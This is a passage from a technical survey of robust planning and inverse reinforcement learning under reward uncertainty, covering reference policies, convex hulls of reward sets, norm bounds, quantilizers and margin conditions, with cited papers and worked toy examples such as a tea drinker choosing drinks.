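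They warn that if S is too rich, the result will be almost identical to the reference, because some reward model will penalise any departure from it. Including the zero reward in S is enough to cause this. Under the zero reward, the objective is −β KL(π, π_ref), which is negative for every policy except the reference. The reference scores zero under every reward, so it is the only optimum. Without the KL penalty, all policies at least as good as the reference under every reward in S would tie, and the penalty breaks the tie in favour of the reference.

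Fisch and colleagues also state that the solution is the policy closest to the reference among those optimal for a single reward model in S. This requires S to contain the averages of its members. For example, suppose there are two responses, the reference picks them equally often, and S contains only two reward models, each giving 1 to a different response and 0 to the other. The optimal policy for either model then does worse than the reference in the worst case.

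For training, they replace the objective with an approximate loss that fits the policy to a reward model and penalises distance from the reference. They tested this method on summaries of online posts, with a separate "oracle" reward model standing in for human judgement. Each training set had 30,000 comparisons, and the longer summary won 20 to 80 per cent of them, depending on the set. The version with a set of rewards used five reward models trained on data with different length biases.

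When the longer summary won no more than half the time, this version generally did best, and all methods that fitted the policy to a reward model beat two standard methods, DPO and IPO. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time, a single reward model did best. On a dataset of helpful dialogue with no added bias, the five-model version won 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 per cent.

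These results provide little evidence about the reference itself. On each batch of examples, the training loss selects whichever of the five reward models is closest to the current policy, and DPO with the distance penalty but no reward model did no better than the methods that had one. Fisch and colleagues conclude that fitting the policy to a reward model is itself important.

### The reference changes the answer

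For an exactly known soft-optimal expert in the demonstration environment, any reference gives the same ranking. In general, the choice of reference matters. The table gives results for five references on the two routes from Huang and colleagues, with w₁ and w₂ as the only candidate rewards.

| Reference | Its returns under w₁, w₂ | Worst gain, top route | Worst gain, bottom route | Best policy |
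|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 100, 70 | 0 | −10 | Top |
| Bottom route | 90, 90 | −20 | 0 | Bottom |
| Coin toss between the two | 95, 80 | −10 | −5 | Coin toss |
| A third route | 60, 60 | 10 | 30 | Bottom |
| A fourth route | 90, 50 | 10 | 0 | Top |

In the first three rows, the planner returns whatever reference it receives. The same happens when the reference is any mixture of the two routes, because taking the top route more often than the reference does lowers the return under w₂, and taking it less often lowers the return under w₁. In the last two rows, the reference is never better than either route, yet it still determines which one the planner chooses. If we add the zero reward, the positive gains in those rows fall to zero and the two routes tie.

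A policy already in use is a natural reference, since the objective then protects the user from a change that makes things worse. But this protection is only relative to the current policy, so if that policy is poor under the true reward, a planner can still satisfy the objective by keeping it. In a new environment, there may be no established policy to use as the reference.

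## Bounds, norms and restricted classes of rewards

Regret and reference policies change the objective. A planner can instead keep the worst-case return and change the set of rewards, for example by removing the trivial ones, fixing the size of the rest, or allowing only rewards of a certain form. Whether this helps depends on both the remaining rewards and their weighted averages.

### Why deleting the zero reward changes nothing

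The convex hull of a set of rewards consists of all the weighted averages of its members, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. Because return is linear in the reward, a policy's return under an average of rewards is the same average of its returns, which is never below the lowest of them. So

min_{r ∈ R} J_r(π) = min_{r ∈ hull(R)} J_r(π)

and a reward that we delete from R still counts if it is an average of rewards that we keep.

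In the two-route example, Huang and colleagues treat every weighted average of w₁ and w₂ as consistent with the expert's choice. Including these averages does not change any policy's worst case. The average that weights w₁ twice as heavily as w₂ gives (2 × 100 + 70)/3 = 90 on the top route and 90 on the bottom one. This average is trivial, although neither w₁ nor w₂ is, so no policy can guarantee more than 90.

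For an exactly optimal expert, the feasible set contains every trivial reward and its negative. Every policy has a value of zero or less under at least one of the two, so removing the zero reward does not change any policy's worst case.

Fixing the length of the rewards does not help either. Let the length ‖r‖₂ be the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and suppose we admit only compatible rewards of length 1, to exclude the near-trivial ones. A trivial reward of length 1 and its negative still average to zero, and any shorter compatible reward is a weighted average of zero and the same reward scaled up to length 1. The hull and the worst cases are therefore the same as if we had admitted all compatible rewards of length at most 1.

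Suppose a restriction leaves a set of rewards that is bounded and includes its boundary. Then some policy has a higher return than the uniformly random policy under every reward in the set if and only if the set's convex hull contains no reward that is trivial in the target environment.

If an average of rewards is trivial, no policy gains anything over the random policy under that average, so no policy can have a positive gain under every reward that makes it up. Conversely, the minimax theorem, a standard result about two-player games, implies that the best worst-case gain over the random policy equals the random policy's smallest regret over all rewards in the hull. Since the random policy takes every action, it has zero regret only under a trivial reward, where all policies tie.

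Maximin can still select an option when a set fails this hull test. In the two-route example, it selects the bottom route, but under w₁ that route returns 90 and a coin toss between the routes returns 95.

### The order of two corrections

The planner must remove the trivial part of each reward before fixing its length, or it fails the test. The tea drinker example shows why the order matters.

A compatible reward gives tea at least as high a number as coffee. We subtract the trivial part, which is the average of the two numbers, and this leaves x for tea and −x for coffee, with x at least zero. Fixing the length at 1 then leaves only one reward, with x ≈ 0.71. Under that reward, always drinking tea returns 7.1 when γ = 0.9.

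If we instead restrict the rewards to length 1 before subtracting the average, the set again contains a trivial reward and near-trivial ones. The rewards of length 1 include the constant reward of 0.71 for both drinks, which becomes zero, and rewards such as 0.72 for tea and 0.69 for coffee, which become roughly 0.01 and −0.01. Every policy that drinks tea at least half the time therefore has a worst-case return of zero.

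With more states, the trivial part includes all reward shaping, so the planner has to remove one dimension per state. In the demonstration environment this is enough, because no average of the remaining rewards is trivial. The expert does at least as well as the random policy under every compatible reward. If an average of the remaining rewards were trivial, the two policies would tie under that average, and so under every reward in it. Each of those rewards would then be trivial, but the planner has already removed the trivial rewards.

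When the dynamics change, it becomes unclear which trivial rewards to remove. In the savings scheme, the rewards 0, −9, 1 and 10 are trivial under the original rules but not once enrolment is automatic. A planner who removes them assumes that they are not part of the true reward, which the demonstrations cannot confirm. A planner who removes only the rewards that are trivial in the target environment keeps both these rewards and their negatives, so the hull contains zero again.

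The same happens to coffee and water when there is no tea. After both corrections, one compatible reward gives coffee 0.71 and water −0.71, and another does the reverse. Their average is zero, so no policy can guarantee a positive return. Tossing a coin guarantees zero, so it is the maximin policy. This is a reasonable response to missing information, which no choice of offset or scale would have supplied.

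### Boxes and balls

A planner can limit the size of each reward instead of correcting it. The result depends heavily on how the planner measures size. The table illustrates this for a task that never ends, when the planner admits every reward within the limit and doesn't use the demonstrations.

| Limit on the reward | Worst-case return of π | Always tea | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry between −1 and 1 (a box) | −1/(1−γ) | −10 | −10 |
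| Length at most 1 (a Euclidean ball) | −‖d_π‖₂/(1−γ) | −10 | −7.1 |
| Absolute values sum to at most 1 | −max d_π(s,a)/(1−γ) | −10 | −5 |

The box gives the same tie as before, because the worst reward is −1 everywhere. In the Euclidean ball, a large penalty on one action leaves less for the others, and the worst reward penalizes each action in proportion to the time the policy spends on it. The weighted sum of rewards is then −‖d_π‖₂, its lowest possible value. Under the last limit, the worst reward puts the whole penalty on the action the policy takes most.

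The length of d_π is 1 for a policy that spends all its time on one action in one state, and it is lowest when the policy divides its time as evenly as possible. The ball therefore favours policies that spread out their time, whatever the expert did.

Adding the demonstrations back helps only partly. If we keep only the rewards in the ball that value tea at least as highly as coffee, always drinking coffee still has a worst case of −10. The worst case of always drinking tea rises to −7.1, the same as that of the coin toss. Both occur under the constant reward −0.71, the most negative constant in the ball. Worst-case planning now rules out favouring coffee but gives no reason to favour tea over the coin toss.

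The bias from choosing one bounded set over another, which Lazzati and Metelli find hard to assess for regret, is easier to describe for worst-case return, since a box makes every policy equal and a ball prefers variety. (The box is also a biased choice when the planner uses it as a prior for averaging.)

### Preparing for every reward in the ball

The preference for variety can be useful when there is no expert. *Discovering a Set of Policies for the Worst Case Reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that does not yet know its task. The agent can learn several policies in advance and, once it is told the reward, use whichever is best.

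The reward is w·φ, where φ lists d features between 0 and 1, and the weights w can be any vector in the Euclidean ball. They justify the ball by noting that it contains every direction and that scaling a reward does not change which policy is optimal. The scaling argument holds for any single reward, but the worst case over many rewards depends on the shape of the set. For example, they point out that if the weights come from a box instead, the worst weights are always −1 on every feature.

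Let ψ be a policy's discounted feature totals multiplied by (1−γ). A single policy has a worst case of −‖ψ‖₂, so the best single policy is the one with the shortest ψ. For a set of policies, the worst case is

min over w of max over i of w·ψᵢ

The algorithm starts with a set containing one policy, which is optimal for a random reward. It then repeatedly finds the weights under which the current set does worst, learns the best policy for those weights, and adds it to the set. Zahavy and colleagues prove that each addition strictly improves the worst case, and that when the algorithm stops, adding any one policy would not improve it further.

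Zahavy and colleagues also prove that if the feature totals of every policy sum to one, as when each state has exactly one feature, no set of policies has a worst case above −1/√d, where d is the number of features. This is because giving every feature a weight of −1/√d makes the reward constant, so every policy earns −1/√d, even if the agent knows the reward in advance. In a 10 × 10 grid with four types of item to collect or avoid, plus a feature for empty squares, the limit is about −0.45. They report that their algorithm reaches the limit in such settings.

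They then tested the sets on 500 rewards drawn at random from the ball, which measures average rather than worst-case performance. Their algorithm needed four policies to reach an average value of 0.1. Two simpler methods needed more: training policies on random rewards took seven, and training them on one feature at a time took nine. On six simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a walker, their algorithm produced a range of gaits and postures without any task reward.

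These results are good for an agent that must prepare for anything, but a planner with demonstrations has a different problem, because the expert may have had good reason to always do the same thing.

### How rescaling one reward changes the choice

The limits above apply to all rewards at once. If the planner has only a few candidate rewards, the size of each one matters separately. For example, the top route returns 100 under w₁ and 70 under w₂, and the bottom route returns 90 under both.

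| Candidates | Worst return, top / bottom | Maximin choice | Worst regret, top / bottom | Minimax-regret choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | 70 / 90 | Bottom | 20 / 10 | Bottom |
| w₁ and doubled w₂ | 100 / 90 | Top | 40 / 10 | Bottom |
| Tripled w₁ and w₂ | 70 / 90 | Bottom | 20 / 30 | Top |

The regret columns compare only the two pure routes. Doubling w₂ raises the top route's return under w₂ from 70 to 140, so its worst return is now the 100 it gets under w₁. Tripling w₁ raises the return lost by giving up the top route from 10 to 30. In every row the top route still has the higher return under w₁ and the bottom route the higher return under w₂, so no preference has changed.

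With a tolerance of 25, the demonstration is consistent with tripling w₁ but not with doubling w₂. Huang and colleagues also allow the tolerance to be a share of the best return. Under w₂ at any scale, the expert gets 70/90, or 78 per cent, of the best return, so a tolerance of 25 per cent allows doubling w₂.

They also assume "without loss of generality" that all weights lie between −1 and 1. Dividing every admitted weight by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but the tolerance ε is an absolute amount of return, so the bound affects how much error the planner attributes to the expert. For example, allowing weights up to 10 with the same ε gives the same ranking as keeping the bound at 1 and dividing ε by ten.

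One could rescale every candidate reward so that the worse route has return 0 and the better one has return 1. A coin toss between the routes is then optimal under both maximin return and minimax regret. This makes the answer independent of the original units, but it assumes that choosing the wrong route is equally serious under both candidates. Observing which route an optimal expert takes gives no evidence for or against that assumption.

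### Feature weights that sum to one

Syed and Schapire restrict rewards to those whose feature weights are nonnegative and sum to one, which fixes both their sign and scale. This excludes the zero vector and the negative of every vector in the class.

The class is convex, so it equals its own hull, and it passes the hull test if no admitted weighted average of the features is a trivial reward. Whether it passes depends on the features. In a driving task with one feature for avoiding collisions and another for staying on the road, a careful driver can beat a random one on both, so the class passes. But if the features record which of four types of terrain the agent is on, equal weights of 0.25 give a constant reward of 0.25, which is trivial, and with γ = 0.95 no policy can guarantee a return above 5.

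A policy that divides its time equally among the four types achieves this worst-case return of 5, so worst-case planning over this class favours spreading out, as it does over the ball. Demonstrations cannot exclude the equal weights, because every expert is optimal under them. If an expert could have stayed on any terrain and stayed on grass, the weight on grass must be at least 0.25. The worst-case return of staying on grass is then also 5.

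The designer must know the sign of every feature and must not have left any out. The choice of units also matters, because measuring speed in different units changes what a weight of 0.25 on speed means, and so can change which policy has the highest worst case.

If the signs of the weights are right and only their sum is wrong, the damage is small. A gain that is positive for all weights summing to one stays positive, and triples, when those weights are scaled to sum to three. A wrong sign can turn a guaranteed gain into a loss. Suppose a policy gains 8 over the expert on one feature and 2 on another, so the class guarantees a gain of at least 2. If the true weights are −0.5 and 1.5, the gain is −4 + 3 = −1. The class also gives no guarantee for a feature that the designer left out.

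### A ball around a best guess

Sometimes the planner has a best guess r₀, called the nominal reward, and is unsure only how far it is from the true reward. In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) allow every reward whose entries in each state differ from those of r₀ by a vector of length at most α. They show that planning for the worst of these rewards is the same as planning for r₀ with a penalty on the policy.

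As with the ball around zero, the worst deviation in state s lowers the rewards in proportion to the policy's action probabilities π(·|s), which reduces the expected reward by α‖π(·|s)‖₂. The planner can therefore subtract this amount in each state and otherwise plan as usual. The penalty favours random choices because, with A actions, the length of the probability vector ranges from 1/√A, when the policy chooses evenly, to 1, when it always takes the same action.

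In this example, the nominal rewards are 1 for tea and 0.4 for coffee, with γ = 0.9. The table shows how the best policy changes with the radius.

| Radius α | Best policy | Its worst-case return | Does the ball contain a trivial reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Always tea | 7.0 | No |
| 0.5 | Always tea | 5.0 | Yes |
| 1 | Tea 73 per cent of the time | 0.6 | Yes |

The nearest trivial reward gives 0.7 to both drinks and is about 0.42 away from the nominal one. If the radius α is smaller than this distance, tea beats the coin toss under every reward in the ball. If α is larger, tea is still the maximin policy until α reaches 0.6, but the ball now includes rewards under which tea is equal to or worse than the coin toss. As α grows past 0.6, the maximin policy approaches the coin toss.

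If each entry can instead vary separately by up to α, the set is a box around r₀. In a never-ending task, the worst case lowers every policy's return by the same amount, α/(1−γ), so the planner still chooses the policy that is best under r₀.

Derman and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce computation, including when the dynamics are also uncertain, in which case the penalty depends on the values of states as well as on the policy. On a 5 × 5 grid, planning with the penalties took 0.03 seconds, compared with 118.6 seconds for a method that searched for the worst case at every step. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) also presents the equivalence as a way to develop learning methods that have robustness guarantees and need less computation, but the speed is an advantage only if the ball is the right uncertainty set.

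Conversely, many learning algorithms add a penalty to keep the policy random or close to a reference, and each such penalty corresponds to an imagined opponent who changes the reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that the policy such an algorithm learns is optimal under the opponent's worst-case reward. For penalties that meet a further condition, including the usual one based on entropy, it shows that this reward consists entirely of reward shaping, so it is trivial and every policy is optimal under it. But the learned policy does best when the opponent can choose among many rewards and is penalized for moving away from the nominal one.

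Husain and colleagues tested the effect by training simulated robots on an altered reward and scoring them on the original. On a pendulum task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made poor positions look better than they were. Some entropy in the objective improved the score, but too much lowered it. They found the same on a simulated cheetah. A moderate penalty can therefore help against one kind of error in the reward, but its strength has to suit the size of the error.

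Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which rewards a policy is protected against when the penalty is the KL divergence from a reference π₀. Let Δ(s,a) be the amount by which the opponent lowers each reward, and let β be larger when the penalty is weaker. The opponent may choose any Δ that satisfies, in every state,

Σ_a π₀(a|s) exp(βΔ(s,a)) ≤ 1

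Lowering every reward by the same amount breaks this rule, so the opponent must raise some rewards to lower others. Under any permitted change, the policy's return is at least the value of the penalised objective.

If the nominal rewards for tea and coffee are unchanged, the reference policy is a coin toss and β = 1, the best policy takes tea 65 per cent of the time. The opponent's best response lowers the reward for tea by 0.26 and raises the reward for coffee by 0.34, so both are worth 0.74. Brekelmans and colleagues call this indifference, a familiar feature of equilibria in game theory. In a grid where the agent collects a pill and avoids water, the opponent similarly lowers the reward for stepping towards the pill and raises the reward for stepping towards the water. A stronger penalty protects against larger changes but lowers the value that the policy can guarantee.

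All these methods need a nominal reward and a limit on its error, and demonstrations provide neither. If the planner picks an arbitrary compatible reward as the centre, the ball is centred on whatever that reward implies about coffee and water. A small error in the radius has a limited effect. If the true reward lies up to 0.1 beyond the ball in every state, the guarantee in the model of Derman and colleagues falls by at most 0.1/(1−γ), or 1 when γ = 0.9. If the centre is badly wrong, the loss can be as large as the error.

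### Unknown costs with a known average

A planner may have more trust in a way of behaving than in any reward. Suppose a planner must choose once among several options and knows the benefit u(x) of each option x. Each option also has an unknown, non-negative cost c(x). The planner knows only that choosing according to a base distribution b, such as a person's usual behaviour, has an average cost of at most C.

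If the planner chooses x with probability d(x), the worst case puts all the cost on the option that the planner has made more likely by the largest factor:

highest possible average cost = C × max_x d(x)/b(x)

This is because the average cost is the sum of b(x)c(x) × d(x)/b(x). The terms b(x)c(x) add up to at most C, so the average cost is highest when all of C goes to the option with the largest ratio d(x)/b(x).

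For example, suppose 100 plans have benefits of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100. The base distribution picks each equally often, and C is 0.5.

| Choice | Average benefit | Highest possible cost | Guaranteed net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The base distribution | 50.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| The best plan | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| One of the best ten plans at random | 95.5 | 5 | 90.5 |

Choosing at random from the best ten gives the highest guarantee of any distribution. In general, if the ratio is limited to 1/q, the best rule is to take the options with the highest benefits until they make up a share q of the base distribution, and then choose among them in proportion to their base probabilities. Jessica Taylor proposed this rule in 2016 and called it a quantilizer.

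This class passes the hull test when C is small. For a net reward to be trivial, the costs would have to bring every plan down to the same value, which could be no higher than the worst plan's benefit. In the example, the average cost would have to be at least 49.5, far above the assumed 0.5.

The closely related KL penalty also compares the new policy with a reference, but it limits an exponential average of the opponent's changes, whereas the quantilizer limits an ordinary average. If the reference takes an action once in a thousand times, the KL rule with β = 1 lets the opponent lower that action's reward by at most log 1000, or about 6.9. The quantilizer's rule allows a reduction of 1,000 × C, so it protects much better against a rare action that turns out to be disastrous.

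The guarantee assumes that the base behaviour is safe on average, not that it is optimal. If the true average cost is three times C, the highest possible cost triples too, and choosing from the best ten plans still guarantees 80.5. But if the base distribution never includes an option, the average puts no limit on that option's cost, so the planner has to avoid it. The average also has to hold in the target environment. An action that was harmless where the expert acted can have a high cost elsewhere, and the expert's record then puts no limit on that cost.

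## Requiring the expert's actions to be better by a margin

Trivial rewards are compatible with every demonstration because an optimal expert only has to tie with everyone else. A planner can exclude them by requiring more than a tie. For a chosen number β > 0, the margin condition is

A(s,a) ≤ −β for every state s and every action a that the expert avoids there

A(s,a) is again the advantage of taking action a once in state s instead of following the expert. Every departure from the expert's behaviour must therefore reduce the expected return by at least β.

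### What the margin excludes

Under a trivial reward no departure costs anything, so A is zero everywhere and the reward fails the condition. Near-trivial rewards fail too. To see why, let q be the discounted share of time that a policy π spends on actions the expert avoids. Since a policy's return is the expert's return plus its discounted advantages,

J_r(π) ≤ J_r(π_E) − βq/(1−γ)

If the expert avoids at least one action in every state, some policy takes only avoided actions, and q = 1. Every admitted reward then has a spread of at least β/(1−γ), which is 2 when β = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. Averages of admitted rewards also satisfy the condition, so taking the convex hull does not reintroduce trivial rewards.

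If rewards are bounded, the margin also makes maximin copy the expert in the demonstration environment, as minimax regret does. Under the admitted reward that gives the expert its lowest return, any policy that departs from the expert earns at least βq/(1−γ) less than the expert does. The worst case of such a policy is therefore lower than the expert's by at least that amount.

### Tea, coffee and water

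Suppose the menu has tea, coffee and water, the expert always takes tea, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the margin β is 0.2. Tea must then be worth at least 0.2 more than either coffee or water. The lowest possible reward is therefore −0.8 for tea and −1 for each of the other two.

| Policy | Worst case per morning, no margin | Worst case per morning, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always tea | −1 | −0.8 |
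| Tea or coffee by coin toss | −1 | −0.9 |
| Always coffee | −1 | −1 |
| Always water | −1 | −1 |

A single reward, which assigns −0.8 to tea and −1 to coffee and water, produces all the worst cases in the last column. With γ = 0.9, always drinking tea has a worst-case return of −8, compared with −10 for always drinking coffee or always drinking water.

Without the bound, every policy's worst case would again be minus infinity. The value of β would also stop mattering, because we could scale up any reward that makes tea strictly best, however slightly, until tea leads by more than β.

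Let R be the largest absolute value a reward may have. If we multiply both β and R by ten, every admitted reward and every return grows tenfold and the ranking of policies stays the same, so only the ratio β/R matters. With a ratio of 0.2, tea's reward must exceed each of the others by at least a tenth of the full range from −R to R. As the ratio falls towards zero, the original tie returns. At a ratio of 2, the only reward left gives R to tea and −R to the others.

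If tea is removed from the menu, coffee and water both have a worst case of −1, and so does any mixture of them. The margin makes tea better than each of them but gives no information about which of the two is better. The minimax-regret choice is still a coin toss between them, and the margin lowers its worst-case regret only from 10 to 9, because neither drink can now be worth more than 0.8.

New dynamics can create a similar uncertainty. Suppose a walker always takes the left path, which ends at a lake, rather than the right path, which ends at a car park, and then stays at the end for good. In the target environment, the left path ends at the car park and the right path at the lake. The walker may have liked the left path itself or only the lake. With the same β, R and γ, always going left and always going right both have a worst-case return of −10. Choosing by a coin toss has a worst-case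 return of −9.9, because it collects half of the margin in either case. Maximin therefore selects the coin toss, which is reasonable given the available information.

### Using a margin to pick one reward

Most methods with margins use the margin to select a single reward, as Ng and Russell's preference for wide gaps does, and then plan for that reward rather than for the worst admitted one.

In *Maximum Margin Planning* (2006), Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich required a wider gap for policies that differ more from the expert's. With w for the feature weights and Ψ(π) for a policy's feature totals, the method for a single demonstration is

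minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + ζ, subject to w·Ψ(π_E) + ζ ≥ w·Ψ(π) + L(π) for every policy π

The loss L(π) is zero for the expert's policy and could, for example, count the time π spends in states the expert never visits. With this loss, an ordinary planning algorithm can find the policy that comes closest to breaking the condition by adding a reward bonus in each of those states. The slack ζ allows the expert to fall short of the required margin, but with a penalty.

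This approach fixes the scale of w without a separate bound R. Multiplying w by ten multiplies the gaps by ten, so finding the shortest w that achieves a given gap is equivalent to finding the widest gap for a given length of w. But the slack makes the zero vector feasible again, since w = 0 satisfies every inequality once ζ equals the largest loss. A large λ pulls the chosen weights towards zero.

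Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards that depend on the state alone. They added a margin to Ng and Russell's inequality:

(P_{a₁} − P_a)(I − γP_{a₁})⁻¹ R ≥ β for every action a other than a₁

Here R lists the rewards of the states, a₁ is the expert's action, and the left side, multiplied by γ, is the value lost by taking a instead. A problem is β-strictly separable if some R of a fixed size satisfies the inequality in every state. The condition restricts the environment as well as the reward. If two actions lead to the same states with the same probabilities, the left side is zero for every R, so no positive β is possible. The tea drinker's problem is not separable because all drinks lead to the same next morning.

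Metelli and colleagues cite a later result by Komanduru and Honorio that, with two actions and S states, the number of recorded runs required to identify a reward grows at least as fast as S log S. That result applies to picking the right reward from a finite list, not to estimating the whole feasible set.

### Maximising the gap to a worse policy

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, consider a learner who has only recordings and does not know the dynamics. They estimate the feasible set with linear inequalities that require the expert to be optimal within a tolerance ε_g. The zero reward always satisfies them, so even ε_g = 0 never leaves the set empty. To avoid picking a useless reward, they choose the one that maximises

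Σ_{s,a} r(s,a) [ d_E(s,a) − d_sub(s,a) ]

where d_E is the expert's estimated occupancy and d_sub that of a policy known to be worse, such as one that chooses actions uniformly at random. The sum is (1−γ) times the difference between the two returns. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so the maximum is finite, and the zero reward loses to any reward with a positive gap.

Kim and colleagues ran their experiment in random environments with ten states, two actions and γ = 0.95. In every state, the true reward was 1 for the better action and 0.9 for the other, and the simulated expert took the better action only 52 per cent of the time. The learner had runs of 20 steps, two thirds of them from the expert and the rest from the random policy. Kim and colleagues measured the error as the summed absolute difference between the occupancies of the best policy under the learned reward and the best policy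 under the true reward. This error ranges from 0 to 2, and they averaged it over 200 experiments for each sample size.

The linear program generally had lower error than a maximum-likelihood method. With N recorded runs, a tolerance of 0.001/√N worked better than 0.01/√N. Adding people's comparisons of runs reduced the error further, and graded comparisons helped more than simple choices between two runs.

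The tolerances in this experiment are tight enough that, with exact data, they would exclude the true reward from the estimated set. The expert earned 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.9 = 0.952 per step when 1 was available, a shortfall of 0.048, which exceeds even a tolerance of 0.01. A copy of the true reward scaled down to a fifth of its size would meet that tolerance. Excluding the true reward does no harm when the learner plans for a single reward, because the scaled copy ranks policies in the same order. It would matter for a worst-case guarantee, which requires the true reward itself to be in the set. The experiment also tested policies only in the environment where the expert acted, and Kim and colleagues leave transfer to similar environments for future work.

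For comparisons, they let the preferred run fall short of the other by at most ε_r. A negative ε_r requires the preferred run to win by a margin. In the test with comparisons alone, they set ε_r to −0.01, so the preferred run had to win by at least 0.01, which excludes the zero reward.

Kim and colleagues give an example of a person who always prefers a₃ to a₂ and a₂ to a₁. If most of the data compare a₁ with a₂, a maximum-likelihood method with a limit on the size of rewards can wrongly rank a₂ first. Only a negative ε_r ensures that the linear program picks a₃. Kim and colleagues claim that an ε_r of zero also works, but at zero a reward that is equal for all three actions still satisfies every comparison.

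### When no reward satisfies the margin

Without a margin, a small error in the learner's estimate of the dynamics changes the feasible set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues consider tasks of H steps with rewards between −1 and 1, where the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities. Let ρ be the largest error in the probabilities for any action, multiplied by the number of steps remaining. If the learner knows which actions the expert uses, then for every reward in the true set, the estimated set contains one that differs from it by at most 2ρ/(1+ρ) in every entry, and vice versa.

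They show that a margin can destroy this stability. In their construction, an agent makes one choice and then stays in either a good state or a bad state for the remaining H − 1 steps. The expert takes a₁, which leads to the good state with probability ½ + ε. The other action, a₂, leads there with probability ½. The reward is 1 for a₁, −1 for a₂, 1 per step in the good state and −1 per step in the bad one. The expert's action then leads by

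2 + 2ε(H − 1)

and Metelli and colleagues set β for the first choice to exactly this number.

Suppose the learner estimates that a₁ also leads to the good state with probability ½. The two actions then have the same consequences and can differ only in their immediate rewards. Those rewards differ by at most 2, which is less than β, so no reward satisfies the margin and the set is empty. Metelli and colleagues take H ≥ 1 + 1/ε, which makes β at least 4. With ε = 0.01, H must be at least 101 steps, although two steps would be enough to make the set empty.

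(The statement of the example gives the estimate as ½ − ε, but the proof uses ½. With ½ − ε the set would not be empty, because swapping the rewards of the good and bad states restores the full gap. The paper's definition of the margin also allows any advantage to be zero, which would admit the zero reward, whereas the proof requires a₂ to be worse by β.)

The construction uses the largest β that the true dynamics allow, and a planner can avoid the problem by choosing a smaller β. A reward of R for the expert's actions and −R for all others gives every avoided action an advantage of −2R, whatever the dynamics, so the set contains at least one reward whenever β is at most 2R. The ratio of 0.2 in the tea example is far below the limit of 2.

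This reply works only if every state and action can have its own reward. If the reward depends only on the state, the true dynamics in the construction allow a margin of up to 2ε(H − 1), which is 2 with 101 steps and ε = 0.01. Under the estimate of ½, the two actions tie for every such reward, so any positive β makes the feasible set empty. A learner could add slack, as maximum margin planning does, but enough slack makes the zero reward feasible again.

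The planner can detect that something is wrong if the margin leaves the feasible set empty, but not if the margin removes the true reward and leaves others.

### Experts with weak preferences

Suppose the drinker's true rewards are −0.85 for tea and −0.9 for coffee and water. Tea is better by only 0.05, which is less than β, so the margin requirement excludes the true reward. The planner then computes a worst-case return of −8 for always drinking tea, but the true return is −8.5. Always drinking tea is still the right choice in the demonstration environment, because the expert's policy is optimal there even though its lead is smaller than β.

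The mistake can lead to the wrong choice in a new environment. Suppose the target environment charges 0.1 for each tea, in the same units as the reward. The worst case for tea falls to −0.9 per morning, which is still better than −1 for coffee, so the planner keeps buying tea. Under the true rewards, tea is now worth −0.95 and coffee −0.9, so the drinker loses 0.05 every morning. If the drinker were indifferent between the two, the planner would still accept any charge below 0.2 for tea, with no benefit to the drinker.

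Choosing tea every day is not evidence that a person prefers it by at least 0.2. It may suggest that they are not indifferent, but habit can produce the same choices.

Missing data can cause the same error. Suppose an expert values two actions equally but takes one of them only 5 per cent of the time. After 45 recordings, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the rarer action has never appeared. If it hasn't, a learner that uses a margin requires that action to be worse by β, which excludes the true reward. Without the margin, the learner's set would be larger than it should be but would still contain the true reward. Metelli and colleagues prove that the number of recordings needed to estimate the feasible set grows without limit as the probability of the rarest action the expert uses approaches zero.

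Research on safety constraints uses a weaker assumption about ties. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies experts who have different unknown rewards but obey the same cost limits, such as drivers with different destinations who follow the same rules. Its method, CoCoRL, allows any policy whose feature totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals. Since the costs are linear in the features, every such policy respects the limits if the experts do.

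With enough experts who are optimal within the limits, the allowed set comes to include the best safe policy for a new reward from the same distribution. Lindner and colleagues note in a footnote that this can fail if the experts' rewards are all indifferent between policies along an edge of the safe set and the experts never demonstrate the policies at its corners. They suggest ruling this out by assuming that the rewards contain a little noise or that every optimal policy has some chance of appearing.

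Such an assumption makes exact ties unlikely without setting a minimum strength for preferences. That is enough for their result, but it cannot replace β in maximin planning, because if preferences can be arbitrarily weak, the worst-case advantage of tea over coffee is again zero.

A margin also has no effect when the expert uses every action. Lindner and colleagues describe a one-step task with two actions and two cost limits, which together force the expert to choose each action exactly half the time, whatever the expert wants. An observer who doesn't know about the limits concludes that both actions have the same reward, so every compatible reward is trivial. The margin condition excludes none of these rewards because the expert avoids neither action.

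In 10 × 10 grids with limits on visits to certain squares, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, while none of the methods that inferred rewards did. The main tests used a maximum-entropy method to infer the rewards, and a maximum-margin method gave similar results.

### Where β could come from

Demonstrations cannot determine β, because they do not fix the scale of the reward. The planner therefore cannot learn which β is safe by observing more mornings of tea.

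The planner can calculate the largest β that leaves the set nonempty under the estimated dynamics, but this is a poor choice. The construction by Metelli and colleagues shows that a small error in the dynamics can make that β unattainable. Choosing it also assumes that the expert's preferences are as strong as the bounds allow. Kim and colleagues suggest a similar search for ε_r when nothing is known about how people make comparisons, starting with a generous value and reducing it until the set becomes trivial or empty. The search shows which values are possible, but not how strong the person's preferences are.

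People can provide that information directly. In the graded version of their method, Kim and colleagues let a person rate how much better one run is than another, using a number y between −1 and 1. They then require the runs' total rewards to differ by at least c|y|, where the constant c converts ratings into rewards. If c is too large, the true reward fails the requirement. In their simulation, each rating was a random number between zero and 0.2 times the true difference, so any c up to 5 would have been safe. With real people the conversion is unknown, and the feasible set can become empty if the tolerances are too tight.

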